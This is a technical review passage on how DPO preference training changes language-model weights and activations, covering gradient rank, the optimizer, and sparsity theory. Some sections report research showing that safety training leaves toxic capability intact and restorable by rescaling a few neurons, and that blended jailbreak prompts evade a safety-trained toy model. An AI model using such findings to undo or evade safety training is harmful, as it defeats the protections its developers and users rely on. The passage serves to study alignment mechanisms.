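Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on OASST1, a collection of crowd-sourced assistant conversations, and Anthropic HH, a set of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. They froze the token embeddings and set $\beta$ to 1. They computed the final-layer activation shift for each held-out prompt, averaged these shifts to get $v^\star$, and measured each shift's cosine similarity to $v^\star$. The similarities peaked between 0.92 and 0.96.

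They then made a matrix with each prompt's shift as a column and computed its singular value decomposition. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, and the leading direction was close to $v^\star$. When they repeated the analysis for each layer, a single direction dominated from about layer 22 to layer 30 of the model's 32.

The cosines and the singular values largely reflect the same finding. If many vectors share a large average, that average will also be their leading singular direction, because it was not subtracted before the decomposition. Each result does make the other more precise. A cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 means that 85% to 92% of a shift's squared length lies along $v^\star$. If no other direction has more than a hundredth of the leading one's energy, the remaining 8% to 15% must be spread over at least nine to eighteen more directions.

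Neither result tests the derivation's prediction that the shifts point along differences between output embeddings. Raina and colleagues use $v^\star$ for both the average shift and the embedding difference, but they never compare the two. The cosines would be just as high if the shared direction had nothing to do with the embeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. They also report no baseline, such as the same measurement for SFT or for a random weight change of equal size, so we cannot tell whether a cosine of 0.94 is a property of DPO or of the model.

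A clear signal in layers 22 to 30 does not show that DPO changed the weights there. Each hidden state is a running sum, so a shift that begins in layer 5 is still present in layer 25 unless something removes it, and later layers can amplify it. One of the two supporting plots compares the spectral entropy of the DPO model with that of the base model. A base model has no update, so this plot probably shows the entropy of the hidden states themselves rather than of the shifts.

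In a causal test, Raina and colleagues moved hidden states along the preference direction and generated text. Moving the base model's states forward improved alignment scores and lowered toxicity, but moving them too far made the text drift from the prompt. Moving the DPO model's states backwards by about one full $v^\star$ brought its behaviour close to that of the base model. These results show that the direction affects behaviour, which the cosines alone could not show. The reversal is partly expected, because the DPO model's states had all moved by nearly the average shift, so subtracting that shift returns them close to where they started.

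The choice of $\beta$ may also have made a simple result more likely. A pair almost stops contributing to the gradient when its implicit reward margin reaches 4. At $\beta = 1$, the two log-ratios must differ by 4 to reach that margin, compared with 40 at the more common setting of 0.1. Training at $\beta = 1$ can therefore finish after a much smaller change, and a straight-line approximation works best for small changes.

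These results would be difficult to reproduce from the paper. Raina and colleagues do not link to any code or say how many prompts or training runs they used, and they describe the variance of the cosines as low without giving a figure. They report the same spectral pattern for "Mistral-1.3B" but cite no source for that model. Mistral AI became known for an open model with 7 billion weights, so it is unclear which model they tested. Jafari and colleagues still cite the paper as a preprint in 2026, which suggests that it had not appeared in a peer-reviewed publication by then.

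### A shared shift from a full-rank weight update

Raina and colleagues call their matrix of activation shifts the "update matrix" and describe its nearly rank-one structure as low-rank rewiring, which makes their finding easy to mistake for a result about $\Delta W$. For LLaMA-2-7B, the matrix of shifts has 4,096 rows and one column per prompt, so its contents depend on the choice of prompts, whereas $\Delta W$ depends only on the weights.

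A weight update with the highest possible rank can produce shifts that look almost identical. Suppose that the hidden states entering a matrix have the form

$$h_i = 3c + n_i$$

where $c$ is a unit vector common to all inputs and $n_i$ is a unit vector, perpendicular to $c$, that points in a random direction for each input. The common part is three times as long as the individual part. Now let $\Delta W = sQ$, where $s$ is a small number and $Q$ is a 4096-by-4096 orthogonal matrix, which rotates vectors without changing their length. All the singular values of this update equal $s$, so it has full numerical rank, a stable rank of 4,096 and no preferred direction of any kind. The shifts it produces are

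$$\Delta W h_i = s\,(3Qc + Qn_i)$$

Over many inputs the individual parts average out, so the mean shift is about $3sQc$. The cosine between any one shift and the mean is

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} = 0.95$$

This is within the range of cosines that Raina and colleagues report, 0.92 to 0.96. With 500 prompts, the second singular value of the matrix of shifts would be about 2% of the first, well under their 10% threshold. Subtracting the mean shift would remove 90% of each shift's squared length, so the reversal might well succeed too. The common part of the inputs would have to be 2.3 to 3.4 times as long as the individual part to reproduce the full range.

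The shared direction in this example comes entirely from the inputs. The same could happen in real models, since hidden states in trained transformers often have a large component in common whatever the text is about. Raina and colleagues do not report how similar the hidden states were before DPO, so readers cannot rule this out.

The example shows only that parallel shifts are compatible with any rank from 1 to 4,096, not that DPO's weight updates are full-rank. It involves one matrix, whereas a real shift builds up through dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them. A better test on activations would subtract the mean shift and examine what remains. After a rank-one update to a single matrix, the remainders all lie on the same line, while the orthogonal update leaves a different vector for every input. The most direct test is to decompose $\Delta W$.

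Conversely, a low-rank weight change does not always push hidden states in one shared direction. A rank-one update $uv^\top$ shifts its matrix's output along $u$ for every input, but these shifts need not stay parallel through the rest of the model. Jafari and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on the query, key, value and output matrices with the standard DPO loss, using preference pairs that covered many concepts. Each adapter could change each matrix's output in only a few directions, but changing the queries and keys alters which earlier tokens the model attends to, so the same adapter has different effects on different text. For each concept, they compared the average shift with a standard steering vector, and the agreement varied from concept to concept. As they point out, low agreement would not rule out some other fixed direction, but their mathematics is enough to show that a low-rank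 weight change can produce activation shifts that depend on context.

### Toxicity: a simple shift with widely spread causes

Before *D-STEER*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* that DPO shifted the hidden states of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, in a consistent direction. They traced part of this shift to the weights.

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a single vector that separates toxic from non-toxic comments using the model's last-layer hidden states, and it was 94% accurate. They then looked for MLP neurons associated with toxicity. A neuron is one entry of the long vector inside an MLP. The hidden state determines how strongly the neuron activates, and the neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the hidden state. They chose the 128 neurons whose fixed vectors were most similar to the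 probe.

The DPO dataset contained 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, of which training used about 6,000. The chosen continuations were ordinary GPT-2 text, and the rejected ones were generated by using the same probe to push the model towards toxicity. After training, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts designed to elicit toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Training also moved the layer 19 hidden states for different prompts in a consistent direction, away from the region in which a particularly toxic neuron activates.

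Every parameter vector, however, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, and the small changes extended across all the layers. Lee and colleagues concluded that many neurons in earlier layers together produced the shift. Most of these neurons' vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the hidden states, so the steering direction would often appear reversed in the weight changes. These changes still added to the shift because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative value, and multiplying by it reverses the sign.

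This is good evidence for a shared shift, but the experiment's conditions made one likely. The training pairs differed in a single attribute, which the probe had defined as a single direction, so the clustering that Raina and colleagues assume was nearly built into the data. The prompts were also all of one kind, so the experiment cannot show whether the shift is the same for harmless prompts.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues revisited the result on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They set selected neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced. They also tried subtracting the toxicity probe from the final-layer hidden state, which directly tests how much one fixed vector can reduce toxicity. The last two columns of this table give each intervention's reduction as a share of DPO's.

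| Model | Toxicity before | After subtracting the probe | After DPO | Share from the probe | Share from the 256 most toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 70% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 63% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 94% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 50% | 17% |

A single vector accounts for between half and nearly all of the effect, while the toxic neurons account for much less than the earlier explanation implied. Yang and colleagues found that DPO shifted activations across all the MLP neurons. After training, between 52% and 58% of the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, so the net reduction was a small difference between two large opposing effects. When they copied over the activations of all the neurons that contributed less, toxicity fell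 below DPO's level in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B and came close to it in the other two models.

Slightly adjusting many neurons at once, based on whether each one's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity, could also match DPO without any training, though it somewhat reduced text quality. The change in these models was thus fairly simple along one direction in the hidden state but very widely spread across neurons. Neither measurement gives the rank of the weight update.

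### Safety training and the prompts it leaves alone

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) asked which inputs fine-tuning affects. Most of their tests used a model with about 3 million weights and an artificial language in which each prompt combined an operation with some text to apply it to. Some combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" is not. They used DPO, SFT and an unlearning method separately to train the model to follow safe instructions and answer every unsafe one with the same null token.

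Unlike Raina and colleagues, they decomposed the actual weight update for the first MLP matrix in the late layers. Unsafe prompts strongly activated the update's 15 leading input directions, while activation from safe prompts was close to zero. Scaling the whole update up or down also changed the model's behaviour mainly on unsafe prompts.

The hidden activations showed a matching pattern. After safety training, the leading direction accounted for 62% of the variation among unsafe prompts but only 12% among safe ones, so a dominant direction appeared only for unsafe prompts. Jain and colleagues computed these shares by summing the singular values of a covariance matrix, which are already squared, so the percentages are shares of energy.

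Raina and colleagues cite this study in support of their view. It supports the idea of a small, targeted change but fits poorly with a universal shift, because a filter that acts only on unsafe prompts does not move all hidden states along the same vector.

Realistic preference training probably needs more directions than this artificial setting, in which every unsafe prompt had the same one-token target. Real refusals vary in wording, and real preference data covers much more than refusal. Jain and colleagues repeated some of the tests on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with similar results, but they compared the pretrained models with the released chat versions, so the difference includes everything Meta did in between. They looked only at the 15 leading directions and did not report how much of the weight update these contain.

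Later work on larger models mostly suggests a more complicated answer. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that several directions jointly control safety behaviour after safety fine-tuning, and links some of the weaker ones to particular trigger words in the prompt. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measured how far hidden states shifted on 400 benign and jailbreak instructions (jailbreaks are prompts written to get around safety training). DPO shifted them less than SFT on refusals did, and produced only modest gains in safety. This result concerns the size of the shifts, so it doesn't show whether they share a direction.

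*The Value Axis* (2026) adds that the effect can depend on whether the assistant or the user is speaking. The study used DPO to train models that each favoured a particular word, and tracked a direction in activation space that seems to encode whether the model is on the right track. After DPO, the preferred word ranked higher along this direction when it appeared in the assistant's response, but not when it appeared in the user's prompt. A constant offset added at every token could not produce that difference.

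Researchers can also train a steering vector directly on preference pairs, without changing the model's weights. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used a variant of DPO whose only trainable parameter is one vector added at a chosen layer. The vectors changed the model's behaviour as intended, and intermediate layers worked better than early or late ones. As with LoRA, this shows that one direction can be enough for one behaviour, but it does not show that DPO uses only one direction when it can change every weight. The result also gives no reason to think preference training must act in the last few layers, where Raina and colleagues locate its effect.

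### Does DPO teach behaviour without belief?

From their measurements, Raina and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe" and that the model's alignment is therefore shallow. Their reasons are that the change lies along one direction, appears in the upper layers, and can be reversed by subtracting a vector.

These studies do not define or measure belief. Their metrics, such as toxicity, an AI judge's ratings and overlap with reference answers, measure the model's behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a model that has acquired a belief from one that merely acts as if it had. To do that, researchers would first need to say what a belief should predict, for example that the model draws inferences from it and maintains it when a question is rephrased or the context changes.

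The number of directions in which hidden states shift also doesn't show whether training changed a model's beliefs or only its writing style. Researchers have found that models represent some concepts, apparently including truthfulness, along directions that can be identified and manipulated. If a model represents the truth of a claim this way, a change in its belief about the claim could shift its hidden states along one direction, while a new writing style might shift them along hundreds.

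Reversibility is even weaker evidence that fine-tuning made only a superficial change. Anyone who has kept the original weights can undo any fine-tuning exactly by subtracting $\Delta W$, however deep the change was. Undoing it with a single vector is more informative because it shows that much of the effect has a compact description, though a change with a compact description can still be deep.

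The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that preference training can leave the old capability in place. After DPO had made GPT-2 Medium less toxic, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. They describe the capability as bypassed rather than removed. This matters for safety because someone with access to the weights may be able to restore what training suppressed. But it is weak evidence about the model's beliefs, since being able to produce toxic text doesn't require endorsing it.

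Jain and colleagues' small model may be the strongest evidence for something like the broader claim. After DPO at the higher of two learning rates, it gave the null response to 99.6% of ordinary unsafe prompts, but it followed the instructions in 97.2% of jailbreaks made by blending safe and unsafe text. The jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe prompts, so they barely triggered the directions that the weight update had added. If believing that a request is harmful means recognising it in an unfamiliar form, this model had not learned to do so. The same attack succeeded every time after SFT, so the failure is not specific to learning from preferences.

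The results in *The Value Axis* are harder to classify. DPO changed an internal signal that seems to track how well the response is going, so it did more than adjust word choice just before output. But the signal changed only for the assistant's own text, which looks more like a preference about what to say than a change in how the model evaluates the word itself.

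## From token gradients to the accumulated weight change

The derivation in *D-STEER* gives gradients for hidden states, but training changes weights. Backpropagation turns the hidden-state gradients into weight gradients, with every token adding a rank-one matrix to the gradient of each weight matrix. The total weight change need not be low-rank, because a training run adds up far more of these matrices than a weight matrix has dimensions, and because the optimizer rescales the gradient before it changes the weights.

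### One rank-one matrix per token

Consider a single weight matrix $W$. At token position $t$ it receives an activation vector $a_t$ and returns $z_t = W a_t$. Backpropagation supplies an error vector $\delta_t = \partial L / \partial z_t$, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each entry of that output. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ acts at this position only by adding its own value times $a_{t,j}$ to $z_{t,i}$, so its gradient there is $\delta_{t,i}\, a_{t,j}$. The gradient of the whole matrix is the sum over positions:

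$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t a_t^\top$$

Every row of $\delta_t a_t^\top$ is a multiple of $a_t$, so each term has rank one, and a sum of $T$ terms has rank at most $T$.

The DPO gradient for a preference pair sums over both responses. If a pair has 1,000 token positions, counting the prompt once because its activations are the same for both responses, the gradient has rank at most 1,000. That is about a quarter of the maximum for a 4096-by-4096 matrix. A batch of 32 such pairs raises the bound to 32,000, but a matrix of this size can't have rank above 4,096, so the token count doesn't limit the rank of even one ordinary training step.

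Low rank has to come from similarities among the tokens. If all the error vectors or all the activations lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, the gradient has rank at most ten, however many tokens there are. A few tokens can also outweigh the rest. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti et al., 2026) points out that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has entries whose absolute values sum to $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The sum is 0.02 for a token with 99% probability and 1.8 for one with 10%, so tokens with low probability supply most of the gradient.

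Some of these similarities have nothing to do with preferences. Take activations built like the hidden states in the earlier orthogonal-update example, $a_t = 3c + n_t$, where $c$ is common to all tokens and $n_t$ is random. If the error vectors are random too, the gradient is

$$\sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top = 3\Big(\sum_t \delta_t\Big) c^\top + \sum_t \delta_t n_t^\top$$

The part along $c$ has rank one and, on average, nine times the energy of the other part. One direction therefore holds 90% of the energy and the stable rank is about 1.1, although the errors are pure noise. With 32,000 tokens, the exact rank is still 4,096. SFT would show the same pattern, so a low stable rank in a DPO gradient can't be attributed to DPO without a comparison to SFT. DPO may weaken the effect, because the chosen and rejected errors can partly cancel in the sum that multiplies $c$.

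### Structure that comes from the preference pairs

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, give a reason to expect preference data in particular to produce few directions. They model the hidden state of a toxic sentence as the sum of a component common to all text, a toxic component from a low-dimensional subspace, a context component, and noise. A matching non-toxic sentence has the same context component but no toxic component. Subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels the context component, and projecting out the common component leaves only the toxic directions and noise.

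This model led to ProFS, an editing method that needs no training. For GPT-2 Medium, ProFS computed the differences for 500 pairs, took the two leading singular directions, and removed them from the output of each MLP from layer 11 upwards. If $P$ is the projection onto the two directions, the weight change is $-PW_{out}$, which has rank two. Toxicity fell from 48% to about 27%, compared with about 36% after DPO on 2,000 pairs. A rank-two change to each edited matrix is thus enough to produce this reduction, but the result doesn't show whether DPO makes a similar change.

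To connect the two, Uppaal and colleagues derive the first DPO gradient for a simplified model with one matrix between the hidden state and the output embeddings. Up to a constant, each pair contributes

$$e_w x_w^\top - e_l x_l^\top$$

where $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the hidden states for the chosen and rejected responses, and $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the embeddings of the tokens that follow. (The full gradient also subtracts the average embedding under the model's prediction from each $e$, and these averages cancel only if the two hidden states are equal.) They conclude that DPO finds the toxic subspace through a variant of embedding differences. A little algebra shows what this leaves out. With $\bar e$ and $\bar x$ for the averages over the two responses,

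$$e_w x_w^\top - e_l x_l^\top = \bar e\,(x_w - x_l)^\top + (e_w - e_l)\,\bar x^\top$$

The model of toxic text simplifies only the first term, where the context has cancelled. The second term contains the average hidden state with its full context component, and it has low rank only if the token differences $e_w - e_l$ cluster around a few directions. Raina and colleagues made the same assumption and did not test it.

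Uppaal and colleagues also measured the overlap in GPT-2, using preference pairs that Lee and colleagues had built to differ only in toxicity. They computed the first-step DPO gradient $G$ for each MLP output matrix and reported $\lVert PG \rVert_F / \lVert G \rVert_F$, the share of its norm inside the toxic subspace. The share was higher than for a random matrix, and it grew towards the later layers and as the number of pairs rose from 8 to 128. This is good evidence that the gradient favours the toxic directions, but not that they make up most of it. For two directions in a hidden state with 1,024 entries, a random matrix would score about 4%. A score of 20% would be well above that, yet the two directions would hold only 4% of the gradient's squared norm. Since $P$ acts on the output side of the matrix, the measurement concerns the errors $\delta_t$, whereas the argument from the model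 of toxic text concerns the hidden states on the input side.

*Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (Huang and Galatolo, 2026) uses the same contrast to run DPO without backpropagation. The method compares the DPO loss with a perturbation added to the weights and with it subtracted, to decide how far to move. Random perturbations of all 1.5 billion weights in the model would mostly fall in useless directions, so the method confines the input side of each perturbation to one to eight directions, taken from the differences between the activations on the chosen and rejected responses.

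The outer-product formula partly supports this design. Every row of the gradient is a combination of input activations, so it makes sense to search among them. But the rows need not lie in the span of the activation differences, because the term with $\bar x$ falls outside it. Huang and Galatolo compared the difference-based version with a variant that takes its directions from the activations themselves. A language model judged responses to 500 prompts, and the difference-based version won 177 comparisons, lost 159 and tied the rest. A gap of 18 is about one standard error, so the result barely favours using differences.

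Their test of different ranks counts against the idea of a single preference direction. Training was least stable with one direction, drifted less with two, and was steadier with four or eight. They did not measure the rank of an ordinary DPO gradient. Their low-rank steps also need not add up to a low-rank weight change, because the method computes new directions for every batch.

### Do the directions last through training?

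The rank of the accumulated weight change depends on whether the leading directions persist across steps. A thousand rank-one steps along the same direction add up to a rank-one change, but the sum can reach rank 1,000 if the directions differ.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, argued that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly in a small, stable subspace. They studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to all the weights, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. In image classifiers with ten classes, the share of the gradient's squared length within the span of the top ten eigenvectors rose close to 1 early in training. After about 100 steps that span changed little, whereas the span of the next ten kept changing. The networks ranged from one with two hidden layers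 of 100 neurons to ResNet-18, a standard image model.

These directions span all the weights in the network, so even if they stayed fixed throughout training, they would give a low-dimensional training path rather than a low-rank update to each matrix. It is also unclear how many directions the result would predict for DPO. The number of directions matched the number of classes, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while DPO trains it only to rank one of two responses above the other.

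Song and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious objection in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* They trained small networks, including a transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment, until the gradient lay almost entirely in the dominant subspace. When they then projected every later step onto that subspace, the loss stopped falling. When they instead kept only the small part of each step outside it, training worked as well as before.

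Song and colleagues explain this using a loss with two weights, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2)$. At the point $x = 0.01$, $y = 1$, the gradient is $(10, 1)$, so 99% of its squared length lies along $x$. But $x$ accounts for only 0.05 of the remaining loss of 0.55. The random choice of training examples pushes $x$ back and forth across zero, so the steps along $x$ cancel over time, while the small steps along $y$ all point the same way and add up. Consistent with this explanation, the alignment disappeared almost at once when they computed gradients on the full training set, and it returned when they switched back to small batches.

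The strongest direction in each gradient may be nearly absent from the accumulated weight change. Decomposing a single DPO gradient, as Uppaal and colleagues did, therefore doesn't establish the leading directions of the finished update.

The finding seems to have held up. A later study, *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations*, accepts that steps in the dominant subspace make no meaningful progress on the loss, and uses that subspace to explain changes in the sharpness of the loss instead. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that training made no progress when confined to a "bulk" subspace, but this is different from Song and colleagues' bulk, which is everything outside the dominant subspace. The Jacobian study looks at how the final weights depend on the initial ones, and its bulk consists of directions that training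 leaves nearly unchanged. Confining training to about 750 or 1,000 of the other directions did little harm to the final test loss. A small fixed subspace can evidently be enough, but the researchers had to analyse a complete training run to find this one.

### Gradient subspaces in language models

The best-known work on language models considers each weight matrix separately. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, save memory by keeping only the leading $r$ singular directions of each matrix's gradient and running the optimizer in that smaller space. They recompute the directions regularly, for example every 200 steps. They also offer a proof that gradients become low-rank during training. It assumes plain gradient descent and a gradient of the form

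$$G_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(A_i - B_i W_t C_i\right)$$

with $A_i$, $B_i$ and $C_i$ constant for a time. Gradient descent then removes the steep parts of the error quickly and the shallow parts slowly, so what remains of the gradient comes to lie in the few slowest directions.

Without further assumptions about those slowest directions, the proof bounds the gradient's stable rank by $n/2$, where $n$ is the matrix's input width. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix, the bound is 2048, about twice the stable rank of a Gaussian random matrix of the same size.

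A low-rank gradient late in training also says little about the sum of all the gradients. Under the same assumptions, take a direction in which the gradient starts at $g$ and shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the curvature. The total movement in that direction is

$$\eta \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g\,(1-\eta\lambda)^t = \frac{g}{\lambda}$$

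Every direction with a nonzero initial gradient contributes to the accumulated weight change, even if its gradient vanished long before training ended. The gradient late in training reflects only what the model still has to learn, so it can miss directions that contributed earlier.

Zhao and colleagues switch subspaces during training so that the model can learn full-rank weights. They say that a fixed subspace would confine the learned weights to it, and they do not claim that the weight update is low-rank. At $r = 128$, 32 subspaces without overlap would cover all 4,096 dimensions, which takes 6,400 steps at one switch every 200. The discarded part of each gradient may still matter. *Fira* (2024) attributes GaLore's weaker performance relative to full-rank training to the loss of gradient information outside the subspace.

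*GaLore 2* (2025) listed the mechanics of subspace updates among its open questions. *No Subspace to Track* (2026) suggests that much of the subspace's apparent movement was estimation error. At each subspace update, the new set of 128 directions differed from the old one by 96.7% to 99.6% of the amount expected for two unrelated sets, but two estimates made at the same training step differed just as much. Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible. The pattern held in models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and became stronger with size.

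The gradients in that study seem to have a modest number of directions that recur across batches, plus many that depend on which examples were in the batch. If DPO gradients are similar, the accumulated update might have a few dozen strong directions and many weak ones, which would give it a low stable rank but a high numerical rank. But none of these experiments used preference data, and DPO usually starts from a well-trained model and takes far fewer steps than pretraining.

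### How Adam changes the rank

So far the weights have moved in proportion to the gradient. In practice developers mostly train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale every entry of the gradient separately. Adam keeps a running average $M_t$ of the gradient and a running average $V_t$ of its squared entries, and the step is

$$\frac{M_t}{\sqrt{V_t + \epsilon}}$$

with the division done entry by entry and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. At the first step, with the standard correction for the empty averages, each entry is a number divided by its own size. What remains is the sign. This can raise the rank:

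$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & -1.5 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 2.5 & 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the matrix on the left, each row equals the row above plus $(1, 1, 1)$, so the rank is two. The matrix on the right has determinant 4 and therefore rank three. The same pattern holds at any size. For example, a 4096-by-4096 gradient whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $i - j + 0.5$ has rank two, but its sign matrix has rank 4096.

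The stable rank of this large example rises only from 2.0 to about 2.5. Adam has added thousands of weak directions to two strong ones, so whether it "destroys" the low-rank structure depends on the measure of rank.

Taking signs can also preserve or lower the rank. For a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$, the matrix of signs is $\operatorname{sign}(u)\operatorname{sign}(v)^\top$, which also has rank one. The 2 × 2 matrix with 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere has full rank, but its matrix of signs is all ones and has rank one. In later steps, $M_t$ and $V_t$ combine gradients from many batches, and no general rule relates the rank of their ratio to the rank of any one gradient.

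Adam also strengthens weak but consistent signals. If one weight always has a gradient of 1 and another always has a gradient of 0.001, Adam moves both by the same amount, as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible. Song and colleagues found that momentum and Adam both amplify the part of the step outside the dominant subspace, and they think this partly explains why these optimizers work well. AdamW adds another full-rank term by subtracting a small multiple of $W$ at every step. An argument from low-rank DPO gradients to a low-rank weight change must therefore account for the optimizer. GaLore keeps each individual step low-rank by applying Adam inside a low-dimensional subspace.

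### Sasaki and Sato's theory of sparse updates

The most developed theory of DPO's weight changes concerns sparsity. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, want to explain why so many weights appear unchanged after DPO, as Mukherjee and colleagues had reported. They begin by replacing the model with a linear approximation around its starting weights. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in all the weights as one long vector. The implicit reward margin of pair $i$ then becomes an inner product:

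$$m_i \approx \Phi_i \cdot \Delta\theta, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)\big)$$

The feature vector $\Phi_i$ uses the gradients at the start and stays fixed, which turns DPO into logistic regression. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the weight change after time $T$ is

$$\Delta\theta(T) = \sum_i A_i(T)\, \Phi_i$$

where $A_i(T)$ adds up the pair's weight in the DPO gradient over the course of training. A pair that the model soon ranks correctly by a wide margin stops accumulating weight.

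If some weight change ranks every pair correctly, then by a known theorem on logistic regression, the direction of $\Delta\theta$ converges to the maximum-margin direction $u^\star$ as $T$ grows without limit. This direction makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible. Only the pairs at that smallest margin, called support pairs, contribute to $u^\star$.

Sasaki and Sato bound the number of support pairs by $\lambda_{max}/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest margin along $u^\star$ and $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between feature vectors. The bound holds because all support pairs have the same component $\gamma$ along $u^\star$, so having many of them would make the largest eigenvalue large. On 100 pairs from Anthropic HH, the bound was 14 for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

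They then assume that each $\Phi_i$ has at most $s$ nonzero entries, where $s$ is far smaller than the number of weights in the model. The number of nonzero entries in the update direction is therefore at most $s$ times the number of support pairs. They use the term "dual sparsity" for this combination of few support pairs and few weights affected by each pair.

### Does training get close to the limit?

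Sasaki and Sato tracked the share of accumulated weight held by the top 10% of 1,000 pairs to measure how concentrated the weight is. If the weight were spread evenly, that share would be 10%.

| Model | Epoch 1 | Later in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
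| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

The weight does become concentrated in a small share of the pairs, and this happens quickly in the larger models. But after one epoch, a common length for a DPO run, the weight is still spread almost evenly. After three epochs, the other 90% of pairs still hold about half of the weight, so the update is a combination of nearly all the pairs, not of a small support set.

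Reaching the limit would take a very long time. A well-ranked pair's weight in the gradient falls roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin, so the margin grows like the logarithm of time, and reaching a margin of 8 takes about 55 times as long as reaching 4. The change in the model's weights also grows without bound on the way to the limit, while a linear approximation around the starting weights is good only for small changes. One step of the theory's argument therefore requires long training, while another requires short training. When GPT-2 Medium was trained for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs, the change was not small, as the average gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses widened from 12 to 129.

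*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) partially tests the linear approximation. Erdogan trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with ordinary DPO and, separately, with DPO on an exactly linearised version of the model. If ordinary DPO stayed in the linear regime, the two methods should give similar results. Erdogan combined the updates for helpfulness and verbosity, scaling the verbosity update by up to five times. The linearised model's behaviour changed smoothly across this range, but updates from ordinary DPO sometimes made helpfulness collapse or change abruptly. Scaling an update by five goes well beyond normal training, so this shows that the approximation has limits but not that it fails within a typical run.

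The maximum-margin theorem also assumes plain gradient descent. Under Adam, the weight change is no longer a weighted sum of the feature vectors. A weight with a tiny but consistent gradient can move as far as any other, so sparse features would not guarantee a sparse update.

### Shared tokens and near-zero gradients

Sasaki and Sato explicitly assume, rather than derive, that the feature vectors are sparse. Their motivation is that the chosen and rejected responses share many tokens, whose gradients cancel in the difference.

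The cancellation is exact only up to the point where the responses diverge. Suppose two responses of 200 tokens are identical except for the last five tokens. The first 195 tokens have the same gradient in both responses and drop out of $\Phi_i$. For each MLP weight matrix in the last layer, the remaining gradient is a sum of nine outer products, one from the position where the responses diverge and four more from each response, so its rank is at most nine. In earlier layers, there are more outer products because attention carries the errors of the last tokens back to all earlier positions, including the prompt.

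A word that appears in both responses after they diverge has a different context in each, so its gradients cancel only in part. Dutulescu and colleagues compared the gradients of individual rejected tokens with the gradient of the chosen response. Some rejected tokens push the weights in much the same direction as the chosen response, and others push against it. Penalising the first kind less in DPO raised the average score of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model by 0.97 points across 11 benchmarks. This suggests that the overlap in gradients affects training, but the cancellation is far from complete. In many datasets the shared opening is also only a few words long, because the two responses come from different models. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that their source of sparsity may vanish for responses with nothing in common.

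Removing tokens does not by itself create zeros in the gradient, because even one remaining outer product $\delta a^\top$ changes every weight in its matrix unless $\delta$ or $a$ contains zeros. Cancellation reduces the number of rank-one terms and the size of the gradient, so it supports low rank in the last layers more than it supports sparsity in any layer.

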